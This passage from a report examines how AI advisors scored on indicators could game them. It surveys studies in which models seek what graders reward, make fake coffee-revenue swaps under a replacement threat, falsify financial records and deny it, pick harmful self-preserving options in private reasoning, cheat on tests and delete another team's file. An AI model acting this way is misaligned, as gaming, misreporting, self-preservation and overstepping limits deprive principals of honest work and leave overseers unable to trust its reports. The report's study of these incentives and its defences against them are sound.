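An advisor can affect the benchmark through what others do with its advice. It can also gain by choosing recommendations according to how well they will do on the benchmark. *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example.

A developer asks an AI forecaster which technique for *alignment auditing* will prove most effective. Alignment auditing means examining an AI model for goals or habits its developers didn't intend, such as a tendency to deceive them. The developer will reward the forecaster if the technique it names turns out well.

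The developer then needs to measure how well a technique works. Nobody knows how many hidden flaws an ordinary model has, so the developer can't judge a technique by how many it finds there. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, and check whether an auditor using the technique discovers it. The developer uses success on these models as its measure of effectiveness.

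The forecaster now does best by naming the technique it expects to succeed on model organisms. Arun points out that this holds even if the technique fails to catch real misalignment.

In a hypothetical example, technique P finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and technique Q finds 12. P may do better because training a flaw into a model on purpose leaves traces that P is good at spotting. Among flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, P would find 20% and Q would find 50%, but nobody has measured these rates. A forecaster is rewarded for naming P, and the developer comes to rely on it even though Q would find more of the accidental flaws.

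In this report's terms, this is gaming without tampering, because nobody touches the test models or the results, and P really does find 18 planted flaws. Better security around the test therefore wouldn't stop it. Arun calls it measurement tampering and compares it to a thief who puts a photograph of a diamond in front of a security camera, but the comparison doesn't quite fit because the thief interferes with the camera.

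Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy wouldn't help either. If the developer asks how many planted flaws each technique will find, the honest answers are 18 and 12, which still favor P. The forecaster doesn't have to deceive anyone. It may even explain that model organisms differ from real cases, although the reward gives it no reason to. Arun's post mainly describes a method for getting long-range forecasts by asking a model to predict its own later forecasts, and that method still needs a trustworthy measurement at the end.

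The example describes an incentive, and Arun doesn't report an experiment in which a model gave such advice. The example also depends on the ranking of P and Q reversing between planted and real flaws. If model organisms resemble real cases closely enough to rank the techniques correctly, the forecaster that targets the benchmark gives good advice.

### Choosing milestones that are easy to reach

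Manheim observes that students who take easier classes get higher grades, so a college that selects applicants by grades may admit students who care more about grades than about learning. Similarly, an advisor scored on milestones could raise its score by recommending easier ones if it can influence which milestones the principal pursues.

Suppose the regulator can put its effort behind one of two laws this year. Law E requires AI companies to publish a statement of their safety principles. Most companies already have one, so the law will probably pass. Law H requires independent testing before release, which companies oppose. The advisor earns one point if the law it recommends passes. With invented numbers, and assuming that neither law would pass without the regulator's effort:

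| Milestone | Chance of passing | Rise in the chance of a good outcome if it passes | Expected score | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: publish principles | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| H: independent testing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The expected score is the chance of passing. The expected benefit is that chance multiplied by the rise in the chance of a good outcome, so for H it is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Recommending E has about three times the expected score of recommending H, but about one-sixth of the expected benefit.

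Scoring the advisor on the accuracy of its forecasts would also favour E. An honest forecast of 95% has an expected logarithmic score of −0.20, compared with −0.61 for an honest forecast of 30%. A law with a 5% chance of passing would have the same expected score as E, so an advisor scored this way would also have an incentive to recommend laws that are very unlikely to pass.

E looks even worse without the assumption that neither law would pass by itself. If E had a 90% chance without the regulator's help, the regulator's effort adds only 0.05 to that chance and 0.0005 to the chance of a good outcome. A principal that gives full credit for every law that passes after the advice would mostly be rewarding something that was going to happen anyway.

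### Weighting milestones by what they tell you

The obvious correction is to give more points for milestones that better predict the outcome. If the regulator awards 1 point for E and 20 for H, in proportion to how much each raises the chance of a good outcome, recommending H gives the advisor the higher expected score, 6 compared with 0.95 for E.

The weights don't have to be exact. H comes out ahead as long as it is worth more than about 3.2 times as many points as E (0.95 ÷ 0.30). A regulator that is unsure whether H matters ten or thirty times as much as E can still get the right recommendation.

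It is harder if people disagree about whether H works. H has the larger expected benefit only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.032. Suppose one expert estimates the increase at 0.20, and another estimates it at 0.02 because she expects companies to hire lenient testers. The second expert should prefer E, even though the two agree about everything else, and the outcome that could settle their disagreement is years away.

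Past data can also give the wrong weights. Countries with strict testing laws may have fewer accidents because they already had experienced regulators, who pushed for the laws and prevented accidents. Having such a law would then be a strong predictor of a country's safety, but passing one elsewhere would improve safety much less than the data suggest.

The people who set the weights may have their own interests. A company that dislikes H will argue for a lower weight than an organisation that has campaigned for it. Asking the advisor to set the weights would be worse, since it could exaggerate the importance of whatever it expects to pass.

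Even a correct weight can become wrong after the advisor starts work. Suppose the regulator fixes H's value at 20 points, and the advisor recommends a compromise that lets companies choose their own testers and exempts existing models. The law keeps its title, so it still earns 20 points if it passes. Its chance of passing rises from 0.30 to 0.90, but the amount by which passing it would raise the chance of a good outcome falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The advisor's expected score rises from 6 to 18 points, while the expected benefit falls from 0.06 to 0.018. To prevent this, the regulator would have to define the milestone by the law's contents ("a law under which the state appoints the testers") or set the weight after reading the final text.

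### Reforms on paper

Governments have had similar opportunities for decades. From 2003 the World Bank's Doing Business project ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Its measures included how many steps and days it took to register a company or get a building permit. It mostly asked lawyers and other experts how long the procedures should take for a standard imaginary firm. Governments wanted to rise in the ranking, and many changed their rules.

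Some of those changes surely saved people time, but a country could also improve its rank through changes that most firms never noticed. In India, for instance, the project looked only at Mumbai and Delhi, so the government could raise the country's rank by simplifying procedures in those two cities. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Its reforms may have had real effects, but the ranking didn't measure whether they reached anywhere else.

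The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the project's figures with surveys that asked firms how long three such procedures had taken. The official times were a poor guide to what firms experienced. Where governments enforce rules weakly, many firms get a permit much faster than the law implies, often through some kind of deal, so shortening the legal procedure may change little for them.

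The World Bank ended Doing Business in 2021, after an investigation found that its own staff had altered data for several countries. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th in one edition. This was measurement tampering, like the altered exams in Chicago. The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, relies partly on surveys of firms, so a country gains less from changing its rules only on paper.

Pritchett has also worked with Matt Andrews and Michael Woolcock on why so many reforms in poor countries produce so little. In what they call *isomorphic mimicry*, a government copies the form of a successful institution without its function, as a harmless snake may have the colours of a poisonous one. A country can pass a model procurement law and set up an anti-corruption commission while officials keep awarding contracts to their friends. Uganda's anti-corruption laws once received almost full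 marks from international assessors, although bribery there remained common.

In their account, this can go on for a long time because the form brings rewards. Lenders and donors can check within a year whether a law exists, but can't easily check whether officials obey it. Andrews found a similar pattern in how African governments manage public money. They had improved their laws and budget documents, which a few people in a finance ministry can produce, more than how they spent the money, which depends on thousands of officials across the country.

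An AI advisor scored on milestones could raise its score by recommending reforms that a few people can complete in a capital city. The evidence for mimicry, largely case studies of governments, is about people rather than AI, but it shows that a principal can reward such reforms for years without noticing the mimicry.

### The case for easy milestones

Supporters of gradual reform would object that the comparison between E and H treats each law in isolation. An easy law can create an agency, which hires staff and learns how companies work. It can also bring together people who later campaign for a stronger one. Either effect would make E worth more than 0.01.

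The example can include this. Suppose the regulator can pursue E this year and H next year, and that H's chance of passing becomes q if E has passed and stays at 0.30 if it hasn't. The total expected benefit is

0.95 × 0.01 + (0.95 × q + 0.05 × 0.30) × 0.20

If E builds support and q is 0.40, the total is 0.0885, compared with 0.06 for pursuing H alone, so starting with E is clearly better. But E could also make H harder to pass, because legislators may feel they have dealt with the issue. If q drops to 0.20, the total is 0.0505 and the regulator should pursue H alone. The two plans are equally good when q is 0.25, so if a year's delay does no harm, starting with E is worthwhile even if it slightly lowers H's chance of passing.

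The objection is therefore right about many easy milestones, but the scoring is still flawed. With one point for each law, the advisor expects 1.35 points from starting with E if q is 0.40 and 1.16 if q is 0.20, compared with 0.30 from H alone. In both cases, it would recommend E first and say that E builds momentum.

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed demanding safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. The lighter law may give the state the information and experience it needs to pass a stricter one, or the state may go no further.

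Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock favour small steps over grand reforms, as long as each step tackles a problem people actually have and somebody checks whether the problem has eased. A regulator could apply the same test to an advisor that recommends E. If the advisor expects E to build capacity, it should be able to say what the new agency could do in a year that nobody can do now, such as testing a model without the company's help.

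## Whether AI systems would give such advice

People ran the police forces, refineries and schools in these examples, so their record can't settle what an AI system would do. An AI advisor would recommend something like option B, the narrower definition and extra paperwork, more often than by accident only if four things are true:

1. The advisor favours recommendations that raise its score.
2. Some recommendation would raise the score without improving the outcome.
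3. The advisor can find that recommendation.
4. The principal accepts it.

Most of the new evidence concerns how strongly models pursue a score, because developers have that worry about every model they train.

### Models that look for what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's output. One model may score well because it tries to do what the user wants, and another because it works out what the grader rewards. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

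*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To see whether behaviour changed with that belief, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of Python code while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. If the grader's preferences influence the model more than the leadership's do, each copy will drift towards the style it believes the grader rewards. The conflict between grader and leadership is necessary because a model that learned only which style the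 grader rewards might assume that users want that style too.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

The researchers then applied the coding-style test to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to favour the grader grew during the run, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

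| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the rates under the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's apparently good behaviour, at 9%, depended on its belief that honesty would be rewarded.

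These were intermediate versions of a model that is now several generations old. The trend was also weaker on two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested. But the trend fits other results. In their measurements, a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second pair of models showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15. An August study by Anthropic, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

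A reward-seeking advisor could aim its advice at the incident count from its first day, without any training on such counts. It could learn on coding tasks to look for whatever earns the score, then read in its instructions that the regulator scores advice on next quarter's count.

However, an AI advisor might tailor its advice to a different grader. When developers train models on written answers, a person or program usually reads and scores each answer right away. An advisor trained this way may tailor its recommendations to please whoever reads them. That is also a fault, but it leads to advice that sounds good, which needn't lower the count. The experiments on o3 don't show which grader a model would tailor its advice to.

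### Are the indicators too slow to matter?

The best reason to doubt that an advisor would pursue its score is that a quarterly count arrives too rarely to train a model on. If the indicator never affects the model's training, nothing pushes the model towards option B.

This is right about the regulator's own count, though a developer could train on a substitute. Choosing between finished models also takes far less data than training one. Suppose the regulator has five similar regional offices and tries a different advisor in each. Four advisors recommend option A (testing), which brings an office's quarterly count to an average of 80. The fifth happens to recommend option B, which brings the average to 61.5. If the counts vary around these averages only by chance, as assumed earlier for accuracy scoring, the fifth advisor has the lowest count about 82% of the time after one quarter and more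 than 99% of the time after four.

Slow feedback protects the regulator much less than the objection suggests. Real offices do differ in more than luck, so the regulator would need longer to pick out the fifth advisor. Selection also can't create the habit of recommending option B, so at least one of the five has to start with it, for whatever reason.

### Agents with a target to meet

In several experiments, researchers have given AI agents a performance target and observed how they tried to meet it. The most informative is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee trade run by AI agents. The agents manage two farms, two roasters and two shops, and can message and trade with each other freely.

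In the main runs, each agent's only task was to earn as much profit as it could over 90 simulated days. The researchers tested eight models as one of the roasters and saw no misconduct. None of them traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target, or be replaced. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that each roaster sell the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the most a consumer would pay. Each firm would book $30,000 of revenue without any coffee reaching a customer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, declined because the swap "would book revenue that has no real economic substance". Other rivals agreed to similar deals.

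The researchers also tried a profit target of $8,000. Under the simplest accounting, a swap raises profit too, since each firm records its sale immediately and counts the overpriced coffee as an asset. Under stricter accounting, the simulation marks down overpriced stock at the end. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which GPT-6 Astra and its rival made an inflated swap.

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target, simple accounting | Profit target, stricter accounting |
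|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swaps also hurt the real business. In one run, a roaster turned down orders from both shops because filling them would have used up the overpriced beans. Stricter accounting made swaps rare, but the two GPT-6 Astra agents then stopped selling their best coffee to shops towards the end of the run and instead sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed.

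Each pairing was run only three times, and the instructions were extreme. They described revenue as "the only metric used for evaluation and survival decisions" and profit as irrelevant, and they left the method up to the agent. GPT-6 Astra arguably did what its board asked. Few regulators would write such instructions, although a scoring formula that contains only M is nearly equivalent.

One added sentence, either a ban on fraud or a warning about audits, was enough to eliminate the inflated trades. The agents then pursued revenue by legitimate means, such as selling coffee below cost. If the board's real goal is profit, selling below cost to raise revenue is also gaming, and an advisor could recommend it openly.

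In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the agents even falsified accounts. The researchers made a model the financial manager of a company and told it that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years of its records and a loss in the next three. Four models from 2025 each went through the records five times, producing 20 reports for each year.

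| Year | Company's result | Reports with a faked profit | Runs that overwrote the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Three of the four models denied the changes even when the researchers showed them evidence. The threat of dismissal was in the instructions throughout, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of having bad news to report. All of this is measurement tampering, which an advisor without access to the records can't carry out.

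Lu and colleagues also ran a larger test that looks more like advice, because the model only had to choose between two courses of action. In 1,000 invented scenarios, the model could save itself by doing something harmful or accept being shut down. It wrote one line of thought for the public and another that nobody else would supposedly see. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never picked it in private. I would not lean on the 92.7%: asking for a secret inner thought invites a model to write a villain. <!-- -->

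Pressure can also make agents careless without making them scheme. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer-service department where five agents could each compensate a customer up to an individual limit, but the company capped their combined total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The best models exceeded it in two of their six runs, and half of the ten models did so in all six. Under stronger performance pressure, agents paid out more and checked the customer's payment history less often.

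The agents could break the cap together without any of them intending to, because each payment was within the limit of the agent that made it. An advisor could be similarly careless if it recommended whatever lowers the count without considering why the count would fall. After Ma and colleagues changed the workflow's controls, the agents kept to the cap in all 20 new runs.

### How often current models cheat

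Even without a threat, many models cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger audit for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 similar tasks and checked every attempt individually. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test's own files. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four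 cheated more with a warning than without one. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. So the single-sentence instruction that worked in the coffee trade may not work everywhere.

The newest results are much more encouraging for some models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The deletion increased free space, which was the indicator, but harmed the other team.

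| Model | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's report on the tracker. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so whether an AI system would game an indicator depends on the model. A regulator that can choose its advisor can avoid most of the cheating seen in these tests by choosing one of the models that cheated least. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

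There are two reasons not to read 0.8% as the rate at which GPT-6.2 Astra would give gamed advice. First, a reward-seeking model that believes graders punish cheating will also do well on a test for cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 work, warns that a good score then no longer separates aligned models from others. Second, OpenAI cautions about the earlier GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

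The other reason is that a regulator may ask for many proposals and keep one. Suppose it requests 50, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of gaming the count. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. If each has a 4.1% chance, it is about 88%. If the regulator then picks the proposal with the lowest forecast count, it will tend to pick a gamed one. The rates may well be different for advice, but a low rate per proposal can still leave a high chance of choosing a gamed proposal when the regulator chooses by the indicator.

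Complaints from everyday use suggest that gaming is a minor part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 87 as metric spoofing, compared with 1,566 as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Gaming may also be underreported, since users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a misleading number.

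### Finding a recommendation that games the count

Whether an AI advisor could recommend a policy that improves its score without reducing harm depends mostly on which indicator the regulator chooses. If the regulator scored the advisor on deaths recorded by coroners, few policies could lower the number without saving lives, so the advisor would have little opportunity to game the indicator, however strongly its score influenced its advice. Incident counts, published benchmarks and the passage of laws are easier to game.

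A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that an advisor would find a way to game its indicators. A coding agent can run the tests, see what fails and try again within seconds, but an advisor can't test different wordings of a reporting form on a few hundred regulators to see which discourages the most reports.

But an advisor may not need to experiment. GPT-6 Astra proposed its coffee swap on the first day, before it had seen any results. It had worked out the scheme from the accounting rules. When its target was profit, it explained that a sale counts on delivery while purchased stock remains an asset. A regulator's reporting rules are also written down, and inspectors, auditors and economists have published descriptions of how institutions lower their counts. An advisor could propose option B by recalling what other agencies have done.

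An AI advisor would be worse at predicting the size of the effect. The coffee trade did not require GPT-6 Astra to guess how hundreds of companies would respond to a longer form, and real institutions often respond in unexpected ways. An advisor that tries to lower the count will therefore sometimes fail. This limits how much it can gain from gaming, but a policy that discourages reporting can do harm even if it lowers the count less than the advisor expected.

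### Getting the recommendation accepted

The main safeguard these agents lacked is the official who has to sign, and there is evidence that review can work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer read other agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every inflated swap.

In both cases, the cheating was easier to recognize than it would be for the official. Vaid's agents worked under a written rule against writing code to fit particular tests, and the cheat was visible in the code. A coffee price at 33 times what consumers will pay is equally obvious. But no rule forbids an agency from changing what it counts as an incident, and the advisor will supply a reason for doing so. Models seem to do this readily. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute concerned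 with AI risk, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

The official may also want the incident count to fall if the minister judges the agency by it. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash were in a similar position when they accepted most of the swaps offered under a revenue target that they also had to meet. Ma and colleagues found a related weakness in AI agents that reviewed the cause of an incident. When an intern wrongly blamed a supplier, the agents publicly repeated the claim in 1.7% of runs, compared with 20.0% when a vice-president with power over them made it. The minister, unlike the advisor, has such power over the official.

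Once a principal has accepted one gamed recommendation, others may follow. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

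When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and agents in teams not given it cheated in 4 of 68. This is the most direct evidence that telling a model how it will be scored can change what it does.

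Seeing an accepted cheat had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats didn't fully prevent cheating either. The strict AI reviewer left the cheats it rejected on file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them still cheated.

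A regulator's archive of past decisions could have the same effect on an advisor that reads it. If the archive shows that the agency once narrowed a definition and welcomed the lower count, the advisor learns a method and sees a sign that the agency approves of it. This is an extrapolation from programming to policy, and the programming results have important exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A warning from an honest teammate sharply reduced cheating if it came before anyone had accepted a cheat. The habit also largely faded when a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes. On the next problem, 39% of new agents cheated if their predecessors had seen a cheat, compared with 32% if their predecessors had seen none.

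About 80% of Vaid's agents were copies of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the percentages mostly reflect that model's behavior. The ranking of developers also varies across studies. Vaid mentions another experiment from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### How closely these agents resemble an advisor

Some differences suggest that an advisor would game less than these agents. The agents acted for themselves, and most got a score within minutes or simulated weeks. Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, and the coffee roasters had a target that no model had reached honestly. The regulator's advisor can still earn 20 points honestly under movement scoring by recommending option A, which prevents incidents. A regulator is also unlikely to threaten its advisor with replacement, although a developer that quietly drops low-scoring models does the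 same thing.

Other differences point the opposite way. In most of these tests, cheating means breaking a rule, tampering with a scorer or damaging something. A model can avoid all of that and still recommend option B, which is legal and may look sensible. The best models may have low cheating rates because they have learned to respect explicit limits, and option B doesn't cross one. An auditor would also find no trace of option B in code or a log.

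None of these experiments asked a model for policy advice and then scored it on an indicator. The coffee trade comes closest, because GPT-6 Astra's proposals took effect only if someone else agreed. But its partners shared the gain, whereas a regulator that follows gamed advice ends up with more incidents than it could have had.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe the regulator's problem to a model and ask for a recommendation, without listing the options. In half of the runs, they would also tell the model that the regulator will score the advice on next quarter's count. Experts who don't know which instructions the model received would then estimate how each recommendation affects incidents and reporting. With 200 runs in each half, a rise in gamed recommendations from 5% to 15% would be too large to put down to chance. This test would show only what happens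 when a model is told how it will be scored. To learn how training affects the advice, a developer would have to train an advisor on simulated counts and compare its recommendations before and after.

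## Hidden, rotating and randomly chosen indicators

Indicators are harder to game when the advisor doesn't know which one will decide its score. A regulator can arrange this in four ways. It can choose an indicator beforehand without disclosing it (*secrecy*), replace the indicator periodically (*rotation*), publish a list of indicators and draw one at random after receiving the advice, or collect several indicators and, after seeing the results, decide how much weight to give each.

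All four have costs, and Manheim describes the main ones for systems that reward people. Secrecy damages trust, and people who understand neither the goal nor the measure will find their rewards arbitrary. Secrecy also weakens over time, because people learn something from each reward about what earned it, and a manager whose own record depends on the results may hint at what is being measured. Manheim therefore thinks a secret measure works best if an organisation uses it once and then changes it, as schools do with exam papers, though students who know the usual types of question still have an advantage.

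Rotation follows that advice, but a public timetable removes most of the benefit. If the advisor knows that this year's indicator is the incident count, it can target the count this year and something else next year. Rotation on a public timetable helps only when the advice takes effect after the indicator has changed. Rotation also makes years hard to compare, as changing the test did in the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied.

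Choosing indicators at random can look unfair, because it may reward people for something unimportant. Choosing weights afterwards delays feedback and lets whoever sets them favour a friend or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests having someone who isn't involved set the weights, and leaving only part of the formula to be decided afterwards, such as whether to discard an indicator that somebody has gamed. People who know in advance that a gamed indicator can be discarded have less reason to game one.

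Some of these drawbacks are smaller for an AI advisor, since it won't resign over an unfair score as an employee might. Late or noisy scores are still a problem because they slow both training and selection.

### How many indicators are enough?

Suppose an advisor earns 10 points if the indicator the regulator draws has moved in the right direction. The advisor loses 3 points for gaming one indicator and 6 points for recommending a real improvement, which moves all n indicators on the list. These numbers are invented. Since an advisor doesn't carry out its own advice, the deductions stand for how hard each kind of advice is to find and to get past an official.

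| Indicators on the list (n) | Gaming all of them (10 − 3n) | Real improvement (10 − 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 |

Gaming is the better option for the advisor with one indicator, equally good with two, and worse with three. Both options earn the same reward of 10, so a larger reward wouldn't change which is better. That depends on whether gaming every indicator on the list takes more effort than improving the outcome.

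The advisor could also game only some of the indicators. If it games k of the n indicators, it has a k/n chance of earning 10 points and gains an average of k × (10/n − 3) points. With three indicators, each one it games adds a third of a point on average, so its average gain is still at most 1 point. But if the advisor learns which indicator the regulator drew before it gives its advice, it has to game only that one and earns 7 points again.

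An advisor that maximises its expected score has the same incentives under a lottery as under a published average. If the regulator measured all n indicators and awarded points for the share that had moved, gaming k of them would also earn 10k/n. The lottery's advantage is that the regulator has to measure only one indicator, which saves money if each one needs a survey or an audit.

Measuring only one randomly drawn indicator saves effort but makes it harder to choose between advisors. Suppose advice from each of four advisors improves all three indicators by 10%, while a fifth advisor's advice improves one indicator by 25% and leaves the other two unchanged. If the regulator draws one indicator and keeps the advisor with the best result, it keeps the fifth advisor a third of the time. If it averages all three, the fifth advisor scores 8.3%, below the others' 10%, and always loses. A regulator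 that has the resources to measure every indicator on its list should do so.

### Indicators that share a channel

Three indicators protect the regulator only if an advisor has to game each one separately. Suppose the indicators are the number of incidents, the number of people harmed and the cost of the damage, and all three figures come from the same reporting channel. An advisor can recommend closing the channel to save money. If closing it lowers every figure, the advisor nets 7 points after a 3-point deduction, compared with 4 for a real improvement, however many indicators are on the list.

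So the regulator should count channels instead of indicators. Gaming six indicators that arrive through two channels takes only 6 points, so it yields as much as improvement. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat on the tests. Company reports, hospital records, insurance claims and auditors' samples would be better channels, because different people collect them for different reasons.

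The model also assumes that a real improvement moves every indicator in the right direction. That isn't true of the regulator's best policy, option C, which combines testing with confidential reporting. The next table adds a second indicator, the number of incidents that auditors estimate from companies' records, and assumes that their estimate is accurate.

| Policy | Fall in company reports | Fall in auditors' estimate | Average |
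|---|---|---|---|
| A: testing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B: narrower definition, more paperwork | 38.5% | −2.5% | 18% |
| C: testing, confidential reporting | −20% | 25% | 2.5% |

Drawing one of the two indicators at random, or averaging them, is enough to make option A beat option B. But option C, which prevents the most incidents, scores far below both. C would overtake A only if the auditors' estimate had more than about 89% of the weight.

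This is a good argument for choosing the weights afterwards. If company reports rise while auditors find fewer incidents, the regulator can infer that companies are reporting a larger share of incidents, and can give their reports no weight. C then scores 25 and B scores −2.5. However, an official who likes option B could use the same freedom to ignore the auditors.

### When to announce the test

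Keeping indicators secret can also make people give up. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares an exam to a road with police on it. If there are few police, announcing their locations is better, because drivers will at least obey the law there. Secrecy is better when there are many police or the fine is high, because drivers will obey the law everywhere.

Some invented numbers show why. A road is 100 miles long, speeding is worth $10 a mile to each driver, and an officer on a given mile fines everyone who speeds there $100. With 20 officers in secret places, a driver who speeds expects to pay $20 a mile, so nobody speeds. With only five officers, the expected fine is $5 a mile, so everybody speeds, even past the police. Announcing where the five officers are would at least make drivers slow down for five miles. (Real drivers differ in how much they like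 speeding, so the change would be less abrupt.)

In schools, the difficulty of learning corresponds to the benefit from speeding. Students who find learning hard will learn more if they know what is on the exam, while students who learn easily will cover the whole subject if they don't know. Lazear concludes that tests should be clearly defined for younger children and vaguer for advanced students. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), says that the best rule depends on how hard learning is and how much monitoring costs.

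The same reasoning applies to an advisor if harm has many sources that need separate advice. Suppose there are ten sources, the advisor gives up 3 points to produce good advice on each, and it earns 10 points for progress on each source that the regulator checks. If the regulator secretly checks two of the ten, the advisor expects only 2 points for each source it works on, so it neglects them all. If the regulator secretly checks four, the advisor expects 4 points for each and works on all ten. A regulator that can make only two checks would do better to announce them.

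A compromise is to announce a limited set of targets and check only some of them. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police can sometimes do best by alternating ordinary policing with periods of high surveillance, and finds support in Belgian traffic data. On the invented road, five officers somewhere on a known 40-mile stretch raise the expected fine there to $12.50 a mile, so drivers obey the law for 40 miles instead of five. Similarly, the regulator could name six of the ten sources of harm and say that it will check two of them. The advisor would then expect about 3.3 points for work on each of the six, which is just enough to make the work worthwhile.

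A capable AI advisor is probably like the advanced student, because it can give good advice with little effort. That is a reason to keep the indicators secret, although a capable advisor is also better at guessing what the regulator will measure.

### Hidden weights and the dislike of risk

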